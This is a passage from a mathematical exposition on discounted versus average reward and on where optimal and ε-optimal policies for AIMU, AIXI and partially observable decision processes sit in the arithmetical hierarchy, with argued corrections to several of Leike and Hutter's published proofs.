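Vₖ = (1/Γₖ) · (γₖrₖ + γₖ₊₁rₖ₊₁ + …)

be the discounted value of the rewards from step k onwards. The long-run discounted value is the limit of Vₖ as k goes to infinity. Hutter proves his results for a fixed sequence of rewards, which is what a policy produces in a deterministic environment, and writes that the main theorems generalise to random ones.

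The two limits can behave very differently. The table shows, for three reward sequences, what happens to the mean as m grows and to Vₖ as k grows.

| Rewards | Mean | Geometric, γ = 0.95 | Quadratic | Near-harmonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 1, 0, … | 1/2 | Swings between 0.487 and 0.513 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Runs of length 1, 2, 3, 4, … | 1/2 | Swings between 0 and 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Runs of length 1, 2, 4, 8, … | Swings between 1/3 and 2/3 | Swings between 0 and 1 | Swings between 1/3 and 2/3 | 1/2 |

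In the alternating sequence, an agent with geometric weights has a value of 1/(1 + γ) just before a 1 and γ/(1 + γ) just before a 0, so the value does not converge. When runs keep getting longer, the geometric agent's horizon eventually fits inside a single run, and its value comes close to 0 or 1. The horizon of near-harmonic weights grows so fast that a late Vₖ covers many runs, even in the doubling sequence, and averages over them.

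### Which limit implies the other

Hutter measures how far ahead the agent looks by its quasi-horizon, Γₖ/γₖ. This is the number of steps for which the remaining weight would last if every step used up as much as the current one. Suppose that all weights are positive and that they never increase. Hutter then proves three results:

- If the quasi-horizon is always at least some fixed fraction of the agent's age and the mean converges, then Vₖ converges to the same limit.
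- If the quasi-horizon is always at most some fixed multiple of the agent's age and Vₖ converges, then the mean converges to the same limit.
- If both the mean and Vₖ converge, their limits are equal, however the quasi-horizon behaves.

| Discount | Quasi-horizon at age k | At age 100 | Does a limit of the mean imply a limit of Vₖ? | Does a limit of Vₖ imply a limit of the mean? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
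| Geometric, γ = 0.95 | 1/(1 − γ) | 20 | No | Yes |
| Quadratic | k + 1 | 101 | Yes | Yes |
| Power, δ = 0.5 | about k/δ | about 200 | Yes | Yes |
| Near-harmonic | about k ln k | about 460 | Yes | No |

Runs of equal rewards explain the pattern. Late runs must be short compared with the agent's age for the mean to converge, and short compared with the horizon for Vₖ to converge. With geometric weights, the condition on Vₖ is stricter because the horizon stays fixed while the age grows. With near-harmonic weights, the horizon grows faster than the age, so the condition on the mean is stricter.

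To prove the first result, we write the discounted value as a mixture of means. Let δⱼ = γⱼ − γⱼ₊₁, which is never negative because the weights never increase. Each weight γᵢ is the sum of all δⱼ with j ≥ i, so we can regard the discount sequence as a stack of flat layers, each of which gives equal weight to every step up to some step j. Collecting the rewards layer by layer gives

Vₖ = (1/Γₖ) · Σ δⱼ · [ j · U₁,ⱼ − (k − 1) · U₁,ₖ₋₁ ]

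where the sum runs over all j ≥ k. If k is so large that every mean in this formula is within ε of its limit α, then Vₖ is within

(1 + 2(k − 1)γₖ/Γₖ) · ε

of α. The fraction (k − 1)γₖ/Γₖ is less than the age divided by the quasi-horizon. If the quasi-horizon is at least a fixed fraction of the age, this ratio is bounded, so the whole error tends to 0 with ε.

The second proof goes the other way and recovers the rewards from the discounted values. Since Γᵢ · Vᵢ = γᵢrᵢ + Γᵢ₊₁ · Vᵢ₊₁, each reward is

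rᵢ = (Γᵢ · Vᵢ − Γᵢ₊₁ · Vᵢ₊₁)/γᵢ

Adding these up from step k to step m expresses the total reward as a sum of discounted values with non-negative coefficients, minus one leftover term, Vₘ₊₁ · Γₘ₊₁/γₘ. If every Vᵢ from step k onwards is within ε of α, then the mean from step k to step m is within

(1 + 2Γₘ₊₁/(γₘ(m − k + 1))) · ε

of α. If the quasi-horizon at age m is at most cm, this error is at most about (1 + 2c) · ε for large m. The rewards before step k do not affect the limit, so the mean from step 1 converges to α as well.

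For the third result, suppose both limits exist. If the quasi-horizon is at most a fixed multiple of the age, the second result shows that the limits are equal. Otherwise the quasi-horizon exceeds the age at infinitely many ages. At those ages the error in the first proof is at most 3ε, so Vₖ approaches the limit of the mean along them. Vₖ converges, so this must be its limit too. This argument also covers discounts whose quasi-horizon alternates between growing much faster and much more slowly than the age, where neither one-way result applies.

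Power discounting meets both conditions because its quasi-horizon stays close to a fixed multiple of the agent's age, which makes it the boundary case. For these weights, the mean converges if and only if Vₖ does. Quadratic weights behave like power weights with δ = 1, and Hutter recommends them partly because they don't require choosing a time scale in advance.

Hutter also proves that neither condition can be weakened. For every non-increasing discount that violates one of them, some reward sequence has one limit but not the other. For example, if the quasi-horizon is sometimes an arbitrarily large multiple of the age, we can choose widely spaced steps k at which this happens and set the reward to 1 from each step k to step 2k − 1 and to 0 elsewhere. The mean is above 1/2 at the end of each run. If the next run starts after step 8k, the mean falls to 1/4 or less before then, so it never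 converges. Vₖ still tends to 0, because each run has only a tiny share of the remaining discount weight.

The weights must also never increase. If the agent receives 1 at odd steps and 0 at even steps, and only even steps have positive weight, then Vₖ is always 0 although the mean tends to 1/2. Smoothly varying weights can fail too. Hutter considers the weights (2 + cos(π√(2k)))/k² for rewards that alternate between runs of 1s and runs of 0s, with lengths 1, 2, 3 and so on. The ratio of neighbouring weights tends to 1, but the cosine is highest during the runs of 0s and lowest during the runs of 1s. Hutter gives the limit of Vₖ as 1/2 − 1/π, or about 0.18, but that is the limit for weights with 1 + cos in place of 2 + cos. The correct limit is 1/2 − 1/(2π), or about 0.34, which still differs from the mean's limit of 1/2.

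Average reward and discounted value can differ in how well they select policies even when their limits are equal. In the waiting example with permanent rewards, taking at step k gives both a mean and a Vₖ that converge to k/(k + 1), so an agent that maximises the long-run discounted value has no optimal policy either. An agent that maximises its discounted value from step 1 does have one, but it would get a higher average reward by waiting longer. With quadratic weights it takes immediately and averages 1/2. With geometric weights it takes at step 3 and averages 3/4 for γ = 0.9, and it takes at step 31 and averages 31/32 for γ = 0.999. Under every summable discount it takes at some finite step, so its average stays below 1.

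## From the difficulty of the value to the difficulty of the policy

With a summable discount and finitely many actions, an optimal policy always exists, but the compactness proof doesn't show how to find one. Whether a program can follow such a policy, or at least approach it, depends mainly on how hard the optimal value is to compute. Leike and Hutter use the arithmetical hierarchy to measure how hard the value and the policy are to compute, and prove two rules for deriving the policy's difficulty from the value's.

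### The arithmetical hierarchy

The hierarchy starts from the halting problem. A program halts if there is a number k such that it stops within k steps. We can check any particular k by running the program for k steps, so the only difficulty is that the search for k has no upper limit. Logicians write Σ₁ (Sigma-1) for the class of all sets of numbers that can be defined this way, with one "there is" in front of a condition that a program can check. A search eventually confirms that a number belongs to a Σ₁ set if it does, but may run forever if it doesn't.

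By contrast, a program never halts if, for all k, it has not stopped within k steps. Sets with definitions of this form make up the class Π₁ (Pi-1), and a search can refute membership in them but not confirm it. A set in both classes belongs to Δ₁ (Delta-1). For these sets we can run a confirming search and a refuting search side by side, and one must succeed, so Δ₁ contains exactly the sets that an algorithm can decide.

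Higher levels add more quantifiers. A set A belongs to Σₙ if there is a computable relation S such that

x ∈ A exactly when there is k₁ such that for all k₂ there is k₃ … S(x, k₁, …, kₙ)

with n alternating quantifiers. Πₙ is the same except that the first quantifier is "for all", and Δₙ contains the sets that are in both. For example, the deterministic programs that keep printing percepts forever form a Π₂ set, because for every n there must be a k such that the program has printed n percepts after k steps. Only alternations count. Two "there is" quantifiers in a row merge into one, since a single number can encode a pair, and a quantifier with a computable limit, such as "for all i below 100", costs nothing because a program can check every case.

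The levels can also be described using oracles. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers, in one step, any question about membership in a particular set. By a theorem of Emil Post, a set is in Σ₂ exactly when a program with an oracle for the halting problem can confirm its members by searching, and in Δ₂ exactly when such a program can decide membership. The same holds at every level, with an oracle for the hardest Σ problems of the level below. Every Σₙ set and every Πₙ set belongs to Δₙ₊₁. The levels are all distinct because no program with a given oracle can solve the halting problem for programs with that oracle.

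The level Δ₂ matters most here because it is the highest that an ordinary program, without an oracle, can approach. A set is in Δ₂ exactly when some program can guess whether any given item belongs to it, changing the guess only finitely often and ending with the correct answer. Logicians call such sets limit computable. The halting problem is an example, because a program can guess that a given program P never halts, run P, and change the guess if P stops. The final guess is correct, but the fact that a guess of "never" hasn't changed yet doesn't prove that it is final. The set of programs that print forever is not limit computable.

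Leike and Hutter argue that any ideal of a perfect agent must be limit computable, since otherwise it could not guide practical research. This requirement is weak because it puts no limit on how long an algorithm's successive guesses may stay wrong, so an agent could meet it and still be useless in practice.

### Real numbers that a program can approach

Values and probabilities are real numbers, so we also need levels for functions whose results are real numbers.

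| Function | Estimates that a program can produce | Known error? |
|---|---|---|
| Computable | As close to the true value as we like | Yes |
| Lower semicomputable | Rise towards the true value | No |
| Upper semicomputable | Fall towards the true value | No |
| Limit computable | Converge to the true value, possibly rising and falling on the way | No |

In a lower semicomputable environment, the probability of the next percept given the history is the probability of the longer history divided by that of the shorter one. Estimates of both probabilities converge from below, so the quotient is limit computable. But a better estimate of the numerator raises the quotient and a better estimate of the denominator lowers it, and in general the quotient is not semicomputable from either side.

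A function is Δₙ-computable if a program with the oracle for level n can compute it to any accuracy. The program needs no oracle for Δ₁ and the halting oracle for Δ₂. Sums and products of Δₙ-computable functions are Δₙ-computable, and so are quotients if the denominator is never 0.

Leike and Hutter use a slightly different definition, in which a function f is Δₙ-computable if the question whether f(x) exceeds a fraction q is in Δₙ. This is too strict when f(x) can equal q exactly. Suppose an environment gives a reward of 1 when some program P halts, and nothing otherwise. With geometric weights, we can compute the value to any accuracy by running P for long enough, but an algorithm that decided whether the value exceeds 0 would solve the halting problem. Leike and Hutter (2017), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, note that their results also hold for a slightly different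 definition. Their argument for known environments needs the definition by accuracy.

### Policies as sets of numbers

The hierarchy ranks sets of numbers, so we have to represent a policy as a set of numbers. We use the set of all pairs (h, a) where the policy takes action a after history h. Histories are finite, so we can encode each pair as a single number.

A policy that is in Σₙ or Πₙ is automatically in Δₙ. In the Σₙ case, a search can confirm that the policy takes action a after history h, and it can refute this by confirming that the policy takes a different action there. In the Πₙ case, a search can only refute, but because there are finitely many actions, it can confirm a by refuting all the others. So only the Δ levels are needed to rank policies.

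If an agent has a fixed lifetime of m steps, nothing it does after step m affects its value, so its policy is a finite table that a program can store. With two actions and two percepts, the table has 349,525 entries for m = 10. In this sense every agent with a single fixed lifetime is computable, even AIXI, although we may have no way to find out which table is the right one. The halting problem for any single program is computable in the same sense, because either a program that prints "yes" or one that prints "no" gives the right answer.

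To avoid this, Leike and Hutter treat a fixed-lifetime agent as a function of its lifetime m and encode it as a set of triples (m, h, a), so one program has to produce the right actions for every m. A discounting agent doesn't need this if its weights never reach zero, because its table is infinite.

### An exact optimum costs one level

Leike and Hutter show that if the optimal value is Δₙ-computable, then some exactly optimal policy is in Δₙ₊₁, where the extra level comes from ties between actions.

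Let V*(h, a) be the value of taking action a after history h and acting optimally from then on. Suppose there are two actions, α and β, and we can compute V*(h, α) and V*(h, β) to any accuracy. If the values differ, the ranges in which they can lie eventually separate as we reduce the errors, and we know which action is better. If the values are equal, the ranges always overlap, so a program that waits for them to separate never acts, even though either action would be optimal.

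Whether the ranges ever separate is a halting question. A program with a halting oracle can therefore choose β if the oracle confirms that β is better, and α otherwise. This policy is in Δ₂, one level above the value.

Suppose the value is in Δₙ, for any level n, and there are finitely many actions, ranked in some fixed order. The policy takes action a if V*(h, a) is greater than the value of every action ranked before a, and at least as great as the value of every action ranked after it. A search can confirm each "greater than" condition, so these conditions are in Σₙ. Each "at least as great" condition is the negation of a "greater than" condition, so it is in Πₙ. The policy combines both kinds of condition, so it is in Δₙ₊₁. In an environment where no two actions ever tie, the search always ends, and the optimal policy is in Δₙ like the value.

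The extra level is sometimes unavoidable, even if the environment is deterministic and fully known. Suppose the agent first enters the number of a program by pressing α that many times and then β. It then chooses α or β once more, and the environment starts running the program, one step of computation per time step. When the program halts, the environment gives a reward of 1 if the output is 0 and the agent chose α, or if the output is 1 and the agent chose β. There are no other rewards, and every step has positive weight.

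No optimal policy for this environment is computable. Kleene's recursion theorem allows a program to use its own number, so for any computable policy π, we can write a program that computes which choice π makes after entering that program's number. The program then outputs 1 if π chooses α and 0 if π chooses β. Because the program halts, one of the two choices earns a reward, and π makes the other one.

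The example does not rule out computable policies that are nearly optimal. If the program runs for a long time before halting, the reward comes so late that its discounted value is tiny. An agent can simulate the program for a while, choose accordingly if it halts, and otherwise choose either action and lose little value.

### A nearly optimal policy costs nothing

Leike and Hutter's other rule is that if the optimal value is Δₙ-computable, then for every ε > 0 some ε-optimal policy is also in Δₙ. The theorem is true, but their proof has a gap.

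The proof estimates the value of each action to within ε/2 and takes the action with the highest estimate. The true value of that action is less than ε below the best. But this value assumes that the agent acts optimally afterwards, whereas in fact it makes a similar error at every later step. If the action at step t loses at most δₜ, the total loss in normalised value from step t onwards can be as large as

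δₜ + δₜ₊₁ · Γₜ₊₁/Γₜ + δₜ₊₂ · Γₜ₊₂/Γₜ + …

If the error is ε at every step, this bound is ε/(1 − γ) for geometric weights, which is 10ε when γ = 0.9. For quadratic weights, the sum is infinite, so the bound is uninformative.

The procedure in the proof can produce such losses. For ε = 0.1, it in effect rounds each value down to a multiple of 0.05 and breaks ties between actions by a fixed ranking. Suppose that at every step α pays 0.99 and β pays 0.6, with γ = 0.9. Then V*(h, α) = 0.99 and V*(h, β) = 0.1 · 0.6 + 0.9 · 0.99 = 0.951. Both round down to 0.95, so if β comes first in the ranking, the agent takes β forever. Its value is then 0.6, which is 0.39 below the optimum, when the gap should be less than 0.1.

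The result is worse with quadratic weights. Suppose now that β gives no reward. At step k, the current reward has 1/(k + 1) of the remaining weight, so taking β once lowers the value by 0.99/(k + 1). From step 24 onwards this is less than 0.04, both values round to 0.95, and the agent takes β at every step, so it receives no reward when it could have received 0.99 each time.

Shrinking the tolerance closes the gap. At step t, let the agent choose an action whose value is within ε · 2⁻ᵗ of the best. The ratios Γₜ₊₁/Γₜ, Γₜ₊₂/Γₜ and so on never exceed 1, so the total loss from step t onwards is at most

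ε · (2⁻ᵗ + 2⁻ᵗ⁻¹ + 2⁻ᵗ⁻² + …) = ε · 2¹⁻ᵗ

which is at most ε at every age. The policy stays in Δₙ, because a Δₙ-computable value is by definition one that a program with the right oracle can compute to any accuracy, and the program can easily work out which accuracy it needs. The price is extra precision, about one more binary digit for each step of the agent's life.

Leike and Hutter nearly make this repair. At the end of their 2015 paper, they remark that ε may shrink to 0 at any computable rate, so that the policy's value converges to the optimal one. They don't apply this to the errors that build up, and not every rate would be enough. For example, with near-harmonic weights and a tolerance of ε/t, the bound on the total loss is still infinite, because the sum of 1/(t ln t) diverges. Leike's 2016 thesis and the journal article both repeat the proof with a constant tolerance.

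### A known environment

AIMU is the simplest agent to place in the hierarchy because it knows its environment, and the environment is a true probability measure. Leike and Hutter prove that, with a computable discount, AIMU has a limit computable optimal policy and, for every ε > 0, a computable ε-optimal policy. Both results hold for a fixed lifetime and for an infinite discounted future. They follow from the two conversion rules because AIMU's value is computable.

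The percept probabilities are computable even if we are given only estimates that rise towards them, because they add up to 1. Suppose there are two possible percepts and our estimates so far are 0.3 and 0.6. The probability of the first percept is then between 0.3 and 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. As the estimates improve, the gap between these bounds closes, and we know its width at every stage. This does not work for a semimeasure such as AIXI's mixture, whose probabilities may add up to less than 1 by an unknown amount.

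We also need to compute the tail sums Γₜ, which give the discount weight left at each step. Leike and Hutter assume only that the weights are computable, but their proof uses the tail sums too, and these can be incomputable even when every weight is computable. For example, suppose a search runs all programs in parallel and lists those that halt, in the order it finds them. If step t has weight 2⁻ᵖ, where p is the number of the t-th program on the list, then we can compute every weight. But anyone who could compute the sum of the weights could solve the halting problem. To decide whether program p halts, they could run the search until the remaining weights sum to less than 2⁻ᵖ. If p is not on the list by then, it never halts. The summable discounts tabulated earlier all have computable tail sums.

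If the tails are computable, we can cut off the infinite sum of rewards. Leike and Hutter cut it at the first step k for which Γₖ/Γₜ is below ε/2, so the rewards from step k onwards contribute less than ε/2 to the value.

| Discount | Agent's current step | First step left out | Rewards counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric, γ = 0.9 | 1 | 30 | 29 |
| Geometric, γ = 0.9 | 100 | 129 | 29 |
| Quadratic | 1 | 21 | 20 |
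| Quadratic | 100 | 2,001 | 1,901 |
| Near-harmonic | 100 | about 10⁴⁰ | about 10⁴⁰ |

For geometric weights, the first row follows from 0.9²⁸ ≈ 0.052 and 0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047. For quadratic weights, the ratio Γₖ/Γₜ is t/k, so k has to exceed 20t. (The journal article lets the remaining fraction be equal to the limit, which moves the two quadratic cut-offs to steps 20 and 2,000.)

The remaining calculation is finite. We work backwards from the cut-off, averaging over percepts and taking the maximum over actions. This can still take far too long to carry out. With two actions and two percepts, 29 steps have 4²⁹ possible histories, about 3 × 10¹⁷, and the 1,901 steps of the quadratic agent at step 100 have more than 10¹¹⁴⁴.

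The errors from cutting off the sum don't build up, even though the agent repeats this calculation at every step with a new cut-off. Let U be the largest expected discounted reward the agent can collect before its current cut-off. The agent takes the action that achieves this. At the next step the cut-off is the same or later, and rewards are never negative, so the reward just received plus the most the agent can now expect before the new cut-off is on average at least U. The amount still to come tends to 0, so repeating this argument over the agent's whole life shows that it collects at least U in expectation. Since U falls short of the optimum by less than ε/2 of the remaining weight, the agent's expected reward does too.

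This limits the total loss to at most 0.046, half the earlier bound, for the agent that counts 50 rewards at a time under weights 0.9ⁱ. The argument works only if the discount is summable, so it does not cover the undiscounted moving horizon that fails in the waiting example.

Only errors in comparing the truncated values can build up. If the agent compares them with a tolerance of (ε/2) · 2⁻ᵗ at step t, these errors reduce the policy's value by at most another ε/2 in total. The cut-offs in the table are therefore far enough ahead for a policy that is 0.1-optimal at every history, as long as the arithmetic becomes more precise as t increases.

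By the conversion rule, an exactly optimal policy for AIMU is limit computable. A program can put the actions in a fixed order, approximate their values ever more accurately, and reject an action once the approximations show that another is better. Its current guess is the first action in the order that it has not rejected. The program eventually rejects every suboptimal action and never rejects an optimal one, so with four actions its guess changes at most three times. But we cannot tell in general whether the last change has already happened.

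A fixed lifetime sometimes makes the exact optimum computable. If all percept probabilities and rewards are fractions that a program can compute exactly, then so are the values for a lifetime of m steps, and the program can detect ties by comparing them. Exact fractions are not enough for a discounting agent with an infinite future. In the example where the agent enters the number of a program, every probability is 0 or 1, yet no optimal policy is computable.

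It also fails for a fixed lifetime if we can approximate the probabilities to any desired accuracy but not compute them exactly. Suppose that after entering a program's number, the agent makes one last choice. Action α gives reward 1 with probability 1/2. Action β gives reward 1 with probability 1/2 + 2⁻ᵏ if the program halts after k steps with output 0, 1/2 − 2⁻ᵏ if it halts after k steps with output 1, and 1/2 otherwise. As before, no computable policy is optimal, because a program can compute the agent's choice and then halt with the output that makes the other action better.

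### Partially observable Markov decision processes

In a partially observable Markov decision process, the environment has finitely many states, but the agent receives only observations that depend on them. The probability of the next percept can depend on the whole history, because earlier observations carry information about the current state. We can compute the percept probabilities from the transition probabilities, so an agent that knows such a process is a case of AIMU.

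Madani, Hanks and Condon (1999), in *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning*, proved that no algorithm can decide, for every such process and threshold, whether some policy does better than the threshold. Their result covers discounted and undiscounted total reward, average reward and avoiding certain states. It also covers planning problems in which the agent must reach a goal with more than a given probability.

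The proof adapts a result about probabilistic finite automata. Such an automaton reads a word letter by letter and moves at random among finitely many states, with probabilities that depend on the letter. It accepts the word if it ends in one of a designated set of states. No algorithm can decide, for every automaton, whether it accepts some word with probability above a given threshold (Rote, 2024, *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is undecidable*). An agent whose observations carry no information faces the same problem, with actions in place of letters.

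For discounted reward, the undecidability is compatible with AIMU's computable value. We can compute the optimal value to any accuracy, so if it differs from the threshold, we eventually find out which side it is on. If it equals the threshold, the calculation never settles the question. This is the same obstacle as a tie between two actions, with the threshold in place of the second action's value.

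Madani and colleagues add that their results apply to the corresponding approximation problems. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) also lists finding near-optimal solutions under discounted reward as undecidable. If "near-optimal" means within a fixed distance ε of the optimal value, that claim cannot be right for a fixed, known discount factor γ. A process with finitely many states and actions has bounded rewards, so an algorithm can cut off the discounted sum after finitely many steps and calculate an ε-optimal policy.

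Without discounting, the optimal value cannot be approximated in general. Searching through longer and longer plans gives estimates that rise towards the highest achievable probability of reaching a goal, so this probability is lower semicomputable. But no algorithm can, in general, compute upper bounds that converge to it, because a much longer plan may always do much better. No algorithm can even distinguish probabilistic automata that accept some word with probability at least 0.99 from those that accept every word with probability at most 0.01.

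*Decision-Theoretic Planning* points out that planning can be undecidable even when total reward is bounded, as it is for an agent rewarded only for reaching a goal. Discounting helps because it sets one limit on what any plan can still gain after a given step. This limit also guarantees that an optimal policy exists.

The conversion rules also depend on this limit, because without it even exact values may not yield a nearly optimal policy. In the undiscounted waiting example, an agent that follows the exact values waits forever.

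With a fixed lifetime, the threshold question is decidable, but Leike and Hutter cite a proof by Martin Mundhenk and colleagues that it is PSPACE-complete. This makes it as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with polynomial memory. The problem remains PSPACE-complete even when the agent's actions only gather information and don't affect the hidden state. If the agent can see the state, planning takes only polynomial time.

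## AIXI with a fixed lifetime and with discounting: upper bounds

AIMU's value is computable because its percept probabilities add up to 1 and events after the effective horizon have little effect on it. Neither condition holds for AIXI's mixture environment under Hutter's original definition of value. The missing probability raises AIXI one level above AIMU, and the lack of an effective horizon raises it another level if the future is infinite.

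### The iterative value

The original definition, called the iterative value, counts only the rewards in histories that go on forever. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) gives the example of an agent that dies after two steps. The rewards it receives in those steps add nothing to the value.

Let h be a history that ends just before step t, and let ν(h) be the probability of its percepts given its actions. For a later step m, let

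f(m) = max Σ … max Σ ν(e₁…eₘ ‖ a₁…aₘ) · (γₜrₜ + … + γₘrₘ)

where the maxima over actions and the sums over percepts alternate from step t to step m. This is the most reward the agent can expect up to step m, multiplied by ν(h), if only histories that last until step m count. The iterative value is

V*(h) = lim f(m) / (Γₜ · ν(h)) as m → ∞

With a fixed lifetime, the calculation stops at the last step m, so V*(h) = f(m)/(Γₜ · ν(h)). Setting the weights after step m to zero and still taking the limit would not have the same effect, because a history that ended after step m would lose the rewards the agent had collected during its lifetime.

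Leike and Hutter derive their bounds for any lower semicomputable environment, assuming that rewards are non-negative and discount weights are lower semicomputable. AIXI's mixture is such an environment, so every upper bound for AINU also holds for AIXI.

### A fixed lifetime

For any given m, f(m) is lower semicomputable. It combines finitely many probabilities through sums and maxima, and a program can approximate each probability from below. Since no reward is negative, raising these estimates never lowers the result. The denominator Γₜ · ν(h) is also lower semicomputable, and for AIXI it is positive during the lifetime because every finite history has positive probability in some candidate environment. The value is therefore a quotient of two lower semicomputable quantities, which makes it limit computable, or Δ₂.

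Counting quantifiers gives the same level. For a positive fraction q, let q′ = q · Γₜ · ν(h), so that V*(h) ≥ q exactly when f(m) ≥ q′. Let φ(m, k) be estimates that rise towards f(m) as k grows, and ψ(ℓ) estimates that rise towards q′ as ℓ grows. We can make sure that no estimate ever reaches its limit, for example by subtracting 2⁻ᵏ from the k-th one. Then

V*(h) ≥ q ⟺ for all ℓ there is k such that φ(m, k) > ψ(ℓ)

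V*(h) > q ⟺ there is k such that for all ℓ, φ(m, k) > ψ(ℓ)

In the first line, every estimate of q′ is smaller than some estimate of f(m), which is a Π₂ condition. In the second, a single estimate of f(m) is larger than all the estimates of q′, which is a Σ₂ condition. The two conditions differ only when the value is exactly q. Otherwise, the question can be written in both forms, as Δ₂ requires.

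The denominator cancels when the agent compares actions at the same history, but the level stays the same because the agent must still compare two numerators that it can approximate only from below.

### A discounted infinite future

If there is no last step, the limit over m adds a "for all". With the same estimates as before,

V*(h) ≥ q

⟺ lim f(m) ≥ q′

⟺ for all ℓ and all m₀ there is m ≥ m₀ such that f(m) > ψ(ℓ)

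⟺ for all ℓ and all m₀ there are m ≥ m₀ and k such that φ(m, k) > ψ(ℓ)

A program can check the final inequality for any given ℓ, m and k. Each quantifier has its own job:

- "For all ℓ" is there because we know the threshold q′ only from below, so f(m) has to exceed every estimate of it.
- "For all m₀ there is m ≥ m₀" expresses the limit. However late a step m₀ we choose, f must exceed the estimate at that step or a later one. This is enough because f(m) converges.
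- "There is k" is the search for a good enough estimate of f(m).

The two "for all" quantifiers merge into one, and so do the two "there is" quantifiers, which leaves a Π₂ condition. With a fixed lifetime we could also put "there is" first, but that no longer works because an estimate of f that is large at one step can fall later.

The published proofs of this bound need small repairs. Leike and Hutter's 2015 proof starts from V*(h) > q and compares f(m) with q′ itself. This fails if f(m) = q′ + 2⁻ᵐ, which is above q′ at every step but has limit q′. In their journal article, Leike and Hutter thank Manlio Valenti for finding a problem in the earlier proof. They start instead from V*(h) < q and arrive at the Σ₂ condition that there are ℓ and m₀ such that φ(m, k) < ψ(ℓ) for all m ≥ m₀ and all k. Their intermediate steps have the same problem in the other direction, since f(m) = q′ − 2⁻ᵐ is always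 below q′ but also has limit q′. The Σ₂ condition is still equivalent to V*(h) < q if ψ(ℓ) never reaches q′, so the bound holds.

The claim holds for the condition that the value is at least q. It is false under Leike and Hutter's definition of Π₂-computable, which uses the condition that the value exceeds q. Suppose a history specifies a program P. The environment then picks a hidden whole number i with probability 2⁻ⁱ and gives a reward of 1 each time P prints a symbol on input i. If P stops printing, the percepts stop too. The value is above 0 exactly when P prints forever on some input. Stating this takes three alternating quantifiers, and no Π₂ condition can express it for every P.

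The conversion rules need only the "at least" form. A program with the oracle for Δ₃ can decide whether the value is at least 1/2, then whether it is at least 1/4 or at least 3/4, depending on the first answer, and so on. Ten such questions locate the value to within 1/1,024, and more questions give any precision required, so the value is Δ₃-computable.

### Why a tail bound does not settle the limit

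Suppose an environment gives a reward of 1 at each of the first 29 steps and 0 at every later step. After step 29, it produces a percept only when a program P prints another symbol. With geometric weights and γ = 0.9, the first 29 steps carry about 95.3 per cent of the total weight. The iterative value at the start is therefore 0.953 if P prints forever, but 0 if P ever stops, even if it prints a trillion symbols first.

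A cut-off after 29 steps gives 0.953 in both cases. It includes every reward but does not account for whether the history continues, which determines whether the early rewards count.

The discount tail can be used to prove that f(m) converges. Let g(m) equal f(m), except that every history that lasts until step m also gets credit for the entire remaining weight Γₘ₊₁, as if all later rewards were 1. As m grows, g(m) never rises, because at each new step an actual reward replaces part of this credit for a history that continues, and that reward is no larger than the credit it replaces, while a history that ends loses everything. Since g(m) is at most Γₘ₊₁ above f(m), the two have the same limit. Leike and Hutter instead infer the convergence of f(m) from the existence of an optimal policy.

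The discount tail limits how much the value can rise after step m, but not how much it can fall. If the environment is a probability measure, no history ends and f(m) cannot fall. The value then lies between f(m) and g(m), suitably rescaled, and the gap between these bounds closes at a known rate. An infinite future therefore makes AIMU no harder to compute.

The two causes of AIXI's difficulty can occur separately. Suppose an environment may stop, but its probabilities and the discount tails are computable. For example, the environment might produce a percept at step t only if some program has not halted within t steps. Then g(m) is computable and decreases towards its limit, so the value with an infinite future is upper semicomputable, only one level above AIMU's. The second level comes from probabilities that a program can approximate only from below.

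When both causes are present, the limit of f(m) is the greatest lower bound of the numbers g(m), and each g(m) is the least upper bound of a computable sequence of estimates. Xizhong Zheng and Klaus Weihrauch used this pattern to rank real numbers in a hierarchy. *Arithmetic Complexity of Solutions of the Dirichlet Problem* (2026) describes how each further alternation between least upper bounds and greatest lower bounds adds a level to it, just as alternating quantifiers do for sets.

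### The resulting bounds for policies

By the conversion rules, an exactly optimal policy is one level above the value and an ε-optimal policy is on the same level. Leike and Hutter obtain these upper bounds under the iterative value:

| Agent | Future | Value | Optimal policy | ε-optimal policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AINU and AIXI | Fixed lifetime | Δ₂ | Δ₃ | Δ₂ |
| AINU and AIXI | Discounted, infinite | Π₂ | Δ₄ | Δ₃ |
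| AIMU | Fixed lifetime | Δ₁ | Δ₂ | Δ₁ |
| AIMU | Discounted, infinite | Δ₁ | Δ₂ | Δ₁ |

An upper bound alone does not rule out a lower level, but Leike and Hutter also prove hardness results that come close to these bounds.

For AIXI with a fixed lifetime, an ordinary program can converge to a nearly best action at any history. The program keeps refining its estimate of each action's value, holds one action as its current guess, and switches only when another action's estimate is higher by more than ε/2. Because the estimates converge, it switches only finitely often and settles on an action whose value is within ε/2 of the best.

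With an infinite discounted future, a program with a halting oracle can use the same method. The oracle lets it compute each g(m) to any accuracy, and g(m) converges to the value up to a known factor. Without an oracle, the program may never get a good estimate of the limit, because f can fall at any later step.

The first two rows of the table need a weaker definition of "optimal" because, under the iterative value, an environment that can stop may have no policy that is optimal at every history, even with a lifetime of two steps. Suppose the first reward is always 1. At step 2, a safe action gives a reward of 0.2, while a risky action gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/2 and otherwise ends the interaction before the reward arrives.

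| Judged from | Safe action at step 2 | Risky action at step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The start | (1 + 0.2)/2 = 0.6 | 1/2 · (1 + 1)/2 = 0.5 |
| After the first reward | 0.2 | 1/2 · 1 = 0.5 |

At the start, the safe action is better because the risky one could also wipe out the first reward. After step 1, the value no longer includes that reward, so the risky action is better. Every policy therefore falls short of the optimal value at one of the two histories, by 0.1 or 0.3, so no policy is optimal, or even ε-optimal for ε ≤ 0.1.

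Leike and Hutter rely on Lattimore and Hutter's theorem for the existence of an optimal policy, but that theorem assumes that the percept probabilities add up to 1. Their formula still defines a policy without this assumption, because at each history it picks the first action of the best plan from there. The upper bounds apply to this policy, and the ε-optimal bounds apply to policies that pick an action within ε of the best at each history. An agent following one of these policies may change its plans over time, even though its discount weights are time consistent.

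### Solomonoff's prior and its variants

The same levels appear in the simpler problem of predicting a sequence without taking actions. Ray Solomonoff proposed a universal prior, M, for this problem in 1964. M(x) is the probability that a universal computer's output begins with the sequence x when its program is a series of random coin tosses. AIXI's mixture is the counterpart of M for environments that respond to actions.

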